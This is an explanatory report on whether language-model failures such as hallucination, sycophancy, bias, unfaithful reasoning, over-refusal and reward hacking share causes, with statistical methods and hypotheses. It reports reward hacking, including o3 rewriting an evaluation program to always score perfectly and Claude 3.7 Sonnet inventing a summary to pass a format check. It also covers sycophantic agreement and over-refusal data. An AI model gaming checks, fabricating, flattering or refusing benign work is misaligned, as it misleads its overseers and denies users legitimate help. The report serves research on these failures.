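# Do Language Model Failures Share Causes? Correlations Among Hallucination, Sycophancy, Bias and Unfaithful Reasoning

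## Failure modes and what it means for them to be correlated

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Such models run chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers call a recurring type of bad behaviour in these models a failure mode. Examples include made-up facts, flattery of users, stereotyping, inaccurate accounts of the model's own reasoning, and cheating on tasks.

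Researchers often study failure modes one at a time, but it matters in practice whether these failures rise and fall together. If several of them had one cause, a developer might fix them together, and a good result on a test for one would give some reassurance about the others. Otherwise, each would need its own test and remedy.

### The failure modes

Hallucination is stating something false or unsupported as if it were established fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, told it to reply only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that admits it is unsure is not hallucinating, even if a test marks its answer wrong. Only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited define the term as a confident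 or plausible error, so a published "hallucination rate" may well include some admissions of ignorance.

Sycophancy is agreeing with, flattering or giving way to the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, is narrower and covers only answers that match the user's beliefs over the truth. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also includes excessive validation. In one of its cases, recounted by the news site The Decoder, a user had hung trash on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy.

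Social bias here means judging people by stereotypes about their group. A widely used test for it is BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022. Some of its passages introduce two people from different groups but leave out the information needed to answer the question. For example, a passage might say that a boy and a girl sat a maths test, and the question might be which of them did badly. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) explains that the right answer in such cases is always "unknown". A model that picks the girl is relying on the stereotype that girls are worse at maths, which *GG-BBQ* (2025), a German version of the test, gives as an example.

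Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. The reasoning is unfaithful when it does not reflect what led the model to its answer. To test for this, experimenters record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then repeat the question with a hint in front of it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that "a Stanford professor" favours an option the model had not chosen. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, experimenters usually call the reasoning unfaithful. The paper disputes this judgement because reasoning can be faithful without repeating the hint.

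Harmful compliance and over-refusal are errors in opposite directions. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define them as two conditional probabilities:

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe output | toxic prompt)

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | benign prompt)

In their example of the first, DeepSeek-R1-7B wrote an organised argument that pregnant women should let their partners make decisions for them. An example of the second would be refusing to explain "How to kill a python process", a prompt from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) that sounds violent but is about stopping a computer program.

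Reward hacking is scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the intended work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3, given a programming-contest problem, altered the evaluation program to always return a perfect score. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines the behavior as an action that scores highly on the evaluation function but that neither developers nor users intended. This definition also covers cases outside programming, such as a sales agent that logs an invalid sale to reach its quota.

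These definitions overlap, and two measures that count some of the same behaviour will tend to correlate whatever the causes are. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count sycophancy as a form of specification gaming, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) likewise treats it as a kind of reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also built a setting in which one file in a data-entry job is empty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. This is reward hacking by their definition and also hallucination by most definitions. Switching to the professor's answer in the hint test similarly looks a lot like sycophancy, and *Lie to Me* (2026) mentions an earlier comparison of reasoning models that used only sycophancy hints.

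### How training produces a model's behaviour

Training adjusts a model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous corpus. This does not yet make it a good assistant. When Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then drifts through executive orders and internet gambling law to plant breeders' rights.

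Everything after that is post-training, which Lambert divides into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of instructions paired with good responses. Preference fine-tuning uses human judgements of quality. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted reward more likely. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests.

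Training stages differ in what they reward, so a failure can grow at one stage more than at others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that reward hacking was more frequent afterwards in all four, by 32% to 170%. Every stage also adjusts the same weights, so training against one behaviour can alter another, an effect known as spillover.

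### Three meanings of "correlated"

Statistical correlation ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. But a statement like "hallucination and sycophancy are correlated" can mean at least three things, depending on what the data points are.

A positive correlation between hallucination and sycophancy across models means that models that hallucinate more also tend to be more sycophantic. Each model contributes one rate per failure mode, and that rate depends on the test as well as the model. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3's runs on one suite of tasks, and in every run on one task from another suite. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against pooling unlike cases into one rate and recommends that reports of reward hacking state their unit of analysis.

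The data points may instead be answers from a single model, in which case the claim is that answers that give way to the user contain invented facts more often than the model's other answers do. Pooling answers from several models makes it easy to confuse this claim with the previous one. For example, one model might show failure A in half its answers and failure B in half, independently, while another shows each in a tenth, also independently. In a pool with equal numbers of answers from each model, B appears in 43% of the answers with A and 24% of those without it, although neither model tends to combine the two failures.

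The data points may also be changes to a model, where researchers train or adjust it to make A rarer and then measure how B changes. This meaning of correlation is the closest to cause and effect, and the correlation can have the opposite sign from the first kind. In an invented example, three models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and their developers then give all three extra training in refusal.

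| Model | Harmful compliance, before | Over-refusal, before | Harmful compliance, after | Over-refusal, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 30% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| Q | 20% | 20% | 12% | 29% |
| R | 10% | 10% | 5% | 16% |

Across the models, harmful compliance and over-refusal are perfectly correlated before the training and almost perfectly correlated after it. Model P makes many errors of both kinds because it is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, while model R is good at this and makes few. Yet the training lowers harmful compliance and raises over-refusal in every model, because it makes the model more likely to refuse without making it better at telling the requests apart. Someone who saw only the correlation across models would have wrongly predicted that over-refusal would fall along with harmful compliance.

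In real measurements across 21 open models, Hasan and Biswas found a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance. This estimate is imprecise, because even if the models were independent draws, a sample of 21 would be compatible with true values from about −0.46 to 0.41. The results for individual models also suggest that two patterns may be cancelling out. Qwen-2.5-7B is low on both failures (0.80% over-refusal, 0.16% harmful compliance) and Airavata-7B is high on both (40.70% and 11.70%), as in the invented table. Llama-3-8B (11.12% and 0.30%) and DeepSeek-R1-7B (0.26% and 29.71%) look more like one model at two settings of caution.

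*OPIUM* (2026) shows the trade-off within a single model. Strengthening refusal in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by adding a fixed "refusal vector" to its internal activity reduced harmful compliance from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts that got a full answer from 56.3% to 38.4%. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) proposes that safety fine-tuning has the same side effect because the harmful requests in the training data also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to both. The alternative method that *OPIUM* proposes improved on the original model in both respects, with harmful compliance at 27.5% and full answers to harmless prompts at 61.3%. A result of the third kind is therefore always about a particular intervention, and one experiment does not settle how two failures are related.

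### Factors, components and chance

With more than two or three failure modes, a table of pairwise correlations becomes hard to read, and researchers turn to factor analysis. A factor is an unobserved variable inferred from the way several scores vary together. The model is

x = Λf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p tests, with each test rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 across models. The list f holds that model's values on a smaller number of factors, k. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings with p rows and k columns, which measure how strongly each test depends on each factor. The list e holds the part of each score that is specific to that test. The analysis assumes that these parts are uncorrelated with the factors and with one another, so all the correlation between tests comes through the factors. With a single factor, the correlation between two tests is the product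 of their loadings.

Principal component analysis resembles factor analysis, but it doesn't separate the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each one. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among models, whatever its source. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) prefer factor analysis for this reason in *From Benchmarks to Skills*.

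A small case makes the difference visible. Take three failure rates, every pair of which correlates at 0.5:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Each component's variance is an eigenvalue of this table. The first component weights the three rates equally, so we can find its eigenvalue by multiplying the table by (1, 1, 1). Each row sums to 2, so the result is (2, 2, 2) and the eigenvalue is 2. The other two eigenvalues are 0.5 each, which brings the total to 3, so the first component captures 2/3, or 67%, of the variance. In the factor model, each loading has to be about 0.71, since 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 0.5, so the factor accounts for half the variance of each rate and therefore 50% of the total. The extra 17 points in the component come from variation that the three failures do not share.

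A first component that explains 67% of the variance is less impressive than it sounds, because three uncorrelated rates would still give 33%. When all p tests correlate equally at r, the first eigenvalue is 1 + (p − 1)r, so the percentage depends on the number of tests as well as on how strongly they correlate. A good fit to a one-factor model also means little with only three tests. The model has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it can reproduce almost any set of three moderate positive correlations exactly. At least four tests are needed for the fit to be a meaningful check of the model.

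Parallel analysis estimates how many factors are real by comparing the data with random numbers, which also produce some eigenvalues above 1 in a finite sample. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same number of models and tests as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue exceeds the eigenvalue of the same rank in, typically, 95% of the random datasets. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this procedure to 96 model configurations and twelve capability tests. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 against a chance level of 1.79, and the second was 0.91 against 1.57, so the analysis kept one factor. Kaiser's rule, an older method that keeps every eigenvalue above 1, gives the same answer on these data, but it would also have accepted a second eigenvalue of 1.4, which is within the range of chance.

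### Holding capability constant

A factor summarizes correlations, and several different causal structures can produce the same correlations. The most obvious alternative to a cause specific to these failures is general capability. More capable models may make fewer mistakes of every kind, in which case hallucination and bias would decline together even if they shared no more specific cause.

Partial correlation is the standard first check. It is the correlation left between two measures, A and B, after a third, C, has been held constant:

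r(AB·C) = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

Suppose two failure rates correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with a capability score. (If more capable models fail less, both capability correlations are −0.7, and the result is the same.) The partial correlation, controlling for capability, is (0.6 − 0.7²) / (1 − 0.7²), or about 0.22. The two rates share 36% of their variance before the adjustment and under 5% after it. If the capability correlations were 0.8 instead of 0.7, the partial correlation would be about −0.11, so modest differences in these correlations can change its sign.

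Zhu applied the same idea to a whole set of tests by removing from each score the part that a model's release date predicts, then repeating the factor analysis on what remained. In a three-factor solution, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The remaining 0.22 is not yet evidence of a shared cause, because measurement error in the capability scores could produce it alone. Suppose true capability explained all of the 0.6 correlation. Each failure rate would then have to correlate with true capability at about 0.77. If the capability score correlated with true capability at 0.9, each failure rate would correlate with the score at about 0.7, and the formula would still give 0.22.

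Adjusting for capability can also remove too much of the correlation. For example, cleaner training data might make a model both more capable and less prone to hallucination and bias. The data would then be the kind of shared cause this report investigates, and holding capability constant would hide part of its effect.

Models are also not independent of one another, and adjusting for capability does not correct for that. Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance vary less within a model family than between families, and their 21 models include several Llamas and several Qwens. Models in the same family often share training methods and data. A few families could therefore produce a strong correlation across dozens of models because one developer happened to do well on two unrelated problems and another did badly on both.

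## Proposed shared causes and what each predicts

Researchers have proposed several causes that could make these failures correlate. Training might reward confident or pleasing answers, or it might teach a model to pursue a proxy, such as the user's approval, instead of the real goal. It might also select a character whose faults tend to occur together, or leave the model too ready to do whatever a user asks. Weak models might fail at everything. Or the failures might share no mechanism and correlate because careful developers work on all of them. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions, especially about what happens when someone changes a model.

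### Rewards for confident and pleasing answers

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucination partly to pretraining and partly to how developers grade models afterwards. Their pretraining argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. The recognition task uses a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, and the model counts as calling a statement true when it gives that statement a probability above some threshold. Apart from small correction terms, the rate at which the model writes false statements is at least twice its error rate on this task. Birthdays follow no pattern, so no model can classify the ones it has never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,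 2026) points out that recurring patterns such as grammar do not force errors of this kind. The pretraining argument does not involve pleasing anyone, so it gives no reason to expect hallucination and sycophancy to go together.

Grading is a better candidate for a shared cause. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365 of a point, while abstaining scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and only WildBench gave any credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model with an 80% chance of being right would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering,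 and should abstain. This reasoning identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but experiments are needed to show whether training pushes models all the way to it.

The corresponding argument for sycophancy is about human raters. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) recounts, found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training turns such a preference into behaviour. For an idealised version of reinforcement learning, they proved that

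change in the rate of a behaviour = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Here g is 1 if an answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, r is the answer's reward, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. The covariance and Z, the average of e^(βr), are both calculated over the answers the model gave before this training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and agreeing always earns one unit more reward than correcting the user. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e (about 2.72), and the rate rises to 40%. If agreeing earned one unit less than correcting, the rate would fall to 8%.

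The theorem holds for any behaviour, not only sycophancy, so it makes the reward hypothesis precise. Training increases every failure the reward favours and reduces every failure it disfavours. Two failures will therefore increase together if the same reward favours both, even if they have nothing else in common.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidate answers grew, sycophancy increased on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and decreased on the others, which were the majority.

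A bigger problem with treating bad rewards as a shared cause is that the two arguments concern different rewards. A benchmark that gives points only for correct answers encourages guessing, but it does not reward agreeing with a user's mistake. Human raters may favour agreement, yet Kalai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback has reduced some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Hallucination and sycophancy may therefore both come from bad rewards without sharing a cause. To share one, the same reward would have to favour both, as it might when raters prefer a confident answer that also suits the user.

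### A proxy mistaken for the goal

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that hallucination and sycophancy are mathematically the same error. It uses a framework from economics for agents that act sensibly on false beliefs about the world. In its model of sycophancy, an agent can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. Agreeing earns a reward with probability p_S, and correcting earns one with probability p_H.

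The agent doesn't know these probabilities, and its picture of them has only one adjustable number, θ. It assumes that agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ. It therefore cannot represent a world in which both actions usually earn rewards, or one in which neither does. Learning means choosing the θ that best fits the outcomes so far. If the agent has agreed in a share π of past cases, Xu and colleagues show that this value is

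θ = π p_S + (1 − π)(1 − p_H)

The agent then agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects the user if it is below. Since θ depends on π, past behaviour affects what the agent learns, which in turn affects what it does next. Four sets of invented numbers show the possible outcomes:

| p_S | p_H | θ after always agreeing | θ after always correcting | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | The agent ends up agreeing |
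| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The agent ends up correcting |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Whichever habit it starts with persists |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | It switches back and forth |

In the row with 0.7 and 0.9, correcting the user is the better policy. But an agent that has always agreed is rewarded 70% of the time, concludes that correcting would be rewarded only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. Honesty is the only stable outcome when p_H > 0.5 > p_S. If the agent estimated both reward rates accurately, p_H > p_S would be enough.

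Xu and colleagues model hallucination with the same equations they use for sycophancy. Agreement becomes a fluent but false answer, correction becomes a truthful one, and the theorems carry over unchanged. The two failures are therefore identical here by construction. The equations would fit any choice between a tempting proxy and a real goal, and Xu and colleagues also apply them to simple forms of deception. (Strategic deception needs a different model, based on the risk of being caught.) The shared equations don't imply that the failures correlate. The reward probabilities for fluent falsehoods and for agreement are separate numbers, so a language model could be trapped in one failure and safe from the other. A correlation would need a further assumption, for example that a single θ governs both choices.

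The one-number picture is also doubtful as an account of training. If the agent has tried both actions equally often, θ is above 0.5 exactly when p_S is greater than p_H, so the agent picks the better-rewarded action despite its faulty picture. The trap therefore arises only if the agent has tried one action more often than the other. Preference training also often compares two answers directly. If raters choose between agreement and correction, one wins whenever the other loses, so p_S + p_H = 1. The agent's picture is then correct, and there is no trap.

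Xu and colleagues tested the predictions on six models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. They prompted each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and showed it the last ten rounds. In each round a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose AGREE or CORRECT and received a random reward with the set probabilities. The results matched the table's pattern. Models settled on correcting when only correcting was often rewarded, varied widely between runs when both actions were, and switched most often when neither was. But a much simpler rule, repeating an action if it was just rewarded and switching if it wasn't, would produce much the same pattern. The experiment changed no model's weights and included no hallucination task, although they present it as covering hallucination too. It therefore offers no evidence that sycophancy and hallucination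 have a common cause.

### A character with a bundle of traits

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) starts from the fact that human writing is full of characters. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a model has to learn how different kinds of people behave. On this account, pretraining gives the model a large cast of characters, or personas, and post-training narrows down which of them the assistant is. The paper treats each training example as evidence, so training on a response gives more weight to hypotheses about the assistant that predicted the response and less to those that predicted the opposite.

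An invented example shows why traits would then be correlated. Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to the assistant being a bluffer, who flatters half the time and invents facts half the time. It assigns the other 90% to a careful character who does each 5% of the time. Overall, the model invents facts in 9.5% of answers. If it is then trained on one flattering answer and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the bluffer's probability rises to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. The rate of invented facts rises to 29%, although the training example contained none.

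The spillover in this example occurs only because flatterers in the cast are more likely than the other characters to invent facts. Otherwise, the rate would have stayed at 9.5%. The persona hypothesis therefore predicts correlations only between failures that tend to go together in the people and fictional characters of the training data, and one can often guess in advance which those are. For example, Marks and colleagues warn against training an assistant to claim that it doesn't know its instructions when it has been told to keep them secret. They expect this to produce a character more willing to lie in general, whereas training it to answer "I can't say" should not.

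They cite several odd results in support. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Training on insecure code can make a model express malice in unrelated conversations, but the effect is much weaker if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because writing it on request doesn't suggest bad character. The code is essentially the same in both cases, so the difference would be hard to explain by the content of the answers alone.

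However, the hypothesis leaves a lot of room for exceptions. Marks and colleagues attribute un-humanlike mistakes, such as the claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to limited ability to play the character. They also allow that the persona can vary with context, and they are unsure how complete the account is or whether heavier post-training will weaken it. These qualifications are reasonable, but they make the hypothesis hard to refute with any single failure. The best tests are cases where it predicts which traits should spread and which should not.

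### Over-compliance

Researchers who looked for neurons associated with hallucination have suggested a simpler disposition, over-compliance, which is a tendency to satisfy a request even when the model should question or refuse it for the sake of truth or safety. An over-compliant model supplies a fact when it doesn't know the answer, accepts false premises, and helps with harmful requests. The hypothesis would explain hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance, and perhaps also the habit of following a professor's hint. It is compatible with the reward hypothesis, because rewards for confident and pleasing answers could make a model over-compliant.

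Its most distinctive prediction is that over-refusal should fall as the other failures rise. Hasan and Biswas found a near-zero correlation overall, but differences in how well models recognise harmful requests could be hiding the predicted pattern.

"Compliance" is also ambiguous. When DeepSeek-V3 invented Kalai's birthday, it answered the question but ignored the instruction to reply only if it knew, so fuller compliance would have prevented the hallucination. Similarly, a coding agent that reward hacks by rewriting its own scoring program complies with the request to get a high score but disregards what the user wanted done. Unless researchers specify beforehand which part of a request counts when judging compliance, they can attribute almost any failure to over-compliance after the fact.

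### Lack of capability

Weak models may fail more at everything. A model that lacks a fact may invent one, and a model that cannot check a user's claim has little basis for disagreeing. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" across ten trials, while reasoning models count letters correctly. The result of Shapira and colleagues also fits this explanation, because training has little sycophancy to amplify in a model that is nearly certain of the right answer. If a model initially agrees with a false claim in 1% of its answers rather than 20%, the same one-unit reward raises the rate only to 2.7%.

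But a lack of capability cannot fully explain these failures. In a summary of their work for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues point out that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size, but that a model can still avoid hallucinating by abstaining. To do that, it has to recognise the limits of its knowledge, which is different from knowing more. Sycophancy may even get worse as models become more capable, since early studies cited by Shapira and colleagues found that it tended to increase with model size. Reward hacking is also hard to attribute to low capability, because a model has to be fairly skilled to find and exploit a flaw in a scoring program.

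### Separate causes and thorough developers

All the failures could have separate causes and still correlate across models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes this point about abilities. A single dimension captures much of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many unrelated abilities each take separate work to improve, but the abilities improve together because customers want all of them and developers do all the work. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in a second dimension, on which Claude models stand out as good at agentic tasks but weaker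 at advanced mathematics.

Failure rates can also correlate across models without the failures sharing a mechanism inside the model. A developer with a large safety team can test for hallucination, sycophancy, bias and harmful compliance and train against each of them, while a small developer releases a model with all four. The rates would then correlate strongly across models, but reducing one failure would not reduce the others, as it would if they shared a mechanism.

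Epoch AI suggests testing whether a benchmark that measures something unusual still correlates with general capability. The test would carry over well to failures, using a newly discovered failure that no developer has trained against. This failure should correlate with the known ones from the start if the shared cause is deep, but only after developers begin working on it if the correlation is contingent on their efforts. The difficulty, which Epoch AI raises for abilities, is that outsiders don't know what is in the training data and so can't be sure what counts as unusual.

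### Thomson's sampling model

Psychologists had a version of this argument about mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that scores on different tests correlate because they all depend on one general intelligence. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations could arise without a general factor if each test draws on many small processes and different tests happen to share some of them.

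Suppose there are 100 independent processes, each with variance 1 across test-takers, and each test score is the sum of 50 processes chosen at random. Each process in test A has a 50% chance of being in test B, so the tests share about 25. Their covariance is then 25 and each has a variance of 50, so their correlation is 25/50 = 0.5. The overlap is usually between 20 and 30, so most correlations fall between 0.4 and 0.6. With more than a handful of tests, every pair still correlates positively, even though no process is likely to be in all of them.

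Factor analysis would not distinguish a general tendency to fail from many small processes that tests share in part. If one test draws on a share a of the processes and another on a share b, their expected correlation is √a × √b. A one-factor model also predicts that each correlation is a product of two loadings, so on average it fits perfectly even though nothing corresponds to the factor. For language models, the small processes might include recalling a fact, noticing that a question has no answer, giving weight to the user's opinion and recognising a dangerous request. Each failure could draw on several of these without any general tendency to fail.

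Thomson's model allows for spillover. If a fix shifts all 50 of test A's processes equally, test B moves about half as far as A, because it shares half of them. A fix that changes only the 25 processes that B doesn't use improves A and leaves B unchanged. Two fixes for the same failure could therefore have different side effects, and a single case of spillover is weak evidence for a general cause. The evidence would be stronger if many different ways of changing one failure all moved the others in the same direction.

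### What each hypothesis predicts

The hypotheses differ less in what they predict for scores across models than in what they predict for deliberate changes to a model.

| Hypothesis | Scores across models | Training in one failure | Internal components | Fixing one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for confident or pleasing answers | Failures favoured by the same reward rise together | Others grow only if the same reward favours them | No shared component needed | Better grading or preference data reduces the failures that the old reward favoured |
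| Proxy mistaken for the goal | No clear prediction unless the failures earn similar rewards | The failure can persist even after honesty pays better; it spreads only if one belief governs several choices | A shared representation of what earns rewards, if one belief governs several choices | Honesty must usually earn a reward and the failure usually must not |
| A character with bundled traits | Failures that go together in human characters correlate | Related traits appear too, but less so if the prompt makes the behaviour innocent | Representations of character, learned in pretraining, drive several failures | A change of character reduces related failures together |
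| Over-compliance | Hallucination, sycophancy and harmful compliance rise together as over-refusal falls | More compliance of one kind brings more of the others | The same components promote all three failures | All three failures decrease and over-refusal increases |
| Lack of capability | Most failures fall as capability rises, and correlations shrink when it is held constant | Others stay the same unless the training damages capability | No component specific to failures | Greater capability helps with most failures; narrow fixes do not spread |
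| Separate causes and thorough developers | Correlations come mainly from differences between developers, and new failures do not fit the pattern | Little or no effect on others | Separate components for separate failures | Only the targeted failure improves |

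## Factor analyses of capability benchmarks

Psychologists developed factor analysis for tests of ability, and most researchers who apply it to language models also use ability scores. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, and one factor accounts for much of the variation in scores. But estimates of that factor's share range from a third to over 90%, largely because researchers choose different models, tests and calculations. Researchers who apply the method to failures have to make the same choices.

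### The first studies

Burnell and colleagues published the first factor analysis of language models in 2023, covering 29 models and 27 tasks by Zhu's count. Kearns (2025) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that they found three correlated factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the common variance (the variation that the factors together explain), more than either of the others. It also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, measured in parameters (weights). The three-factor model fitted badly, scoring 0.70 on an index where social scientists usually want at least 0.90, which Burnell and colleagues attributed to the small sample. Researchers choose a factor's name after seeing which tests load on it, and the tests that loaded on "reasoning" included BBQ, the stereotype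 test.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed apparent near-copies, and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on twelve tests. They expected to find four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, with a general ability above them. That factor model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a smaller one for knowledge and reading, and allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what those factors explained. In this version, the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores, compared with 40–50% in studies of people.

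Ilić and Gignac arrived at this structure after seeing the data, so its good fit is weaker evidence than if they had predicted it. Nine of their twelve tests came from one large multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or more. They acknowledge that the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor.

### Recent results

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Zhu reports a very close figure, 74.5%, for 96 model configurations. The two studies confirm each other less than the match suggests, because both took their scores from a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, and the percentages are shares of different quantities.

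*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure, with the first principal component capturing 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Epoch AI used a wider set of tests and found that the first component captured only about half. Its second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks and negative weight to advanced mathematics and vision. The five models that score highest on this component are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Parallel analysis placed the component on the borderline of what chance would produce.

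| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | common variance, three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% | common variance, five factors |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | total variance |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | up to 39 | about 50% | total variance |
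| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | total variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | common variance, three factors |

Epoch AI has also published rank correlations between pairs of benchmarks, which it sorted into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is 0.73. Epoch's summary gives a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, but its analysis section reverses these figures. The summary is probably right, since it also describes correlations as "nearly as high" across categories as within them. If so, models rank only slightly more similarly on two coding tests than on a coding test and a mathematics test. Some of the correlations are based on as few as five models.

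### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI condenses the shared variation into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 39 benchmarks. The method comes from item response theory, a family of models that educational testers use to estimate a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, give a common version:

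P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, δ is the question's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With α = 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

The index applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Its main advantage is that it can compare two models that haven't been run on the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests. To do this, it assumes that a single dimension is enough to describe capability. The index has a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison, partly because those benchmarks are part of the index. The lowest correlation is 0.46, so the index summarizes some tests poorly.

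### Why the percentages differ

Some of the disagreement is about what the percentage measures. In Zhu's data the first principal component captures 79.4% of the total variance, while the first of three factors has 74.5% of the common variance. This second kind of percentage also depends on rotation, a step in which the analyst redistributes the loadings among the factors to make them easier to interpret. Rotation leaves the correlations between tests unchanged, as an invented example with four tests shows:

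| | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests A and B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
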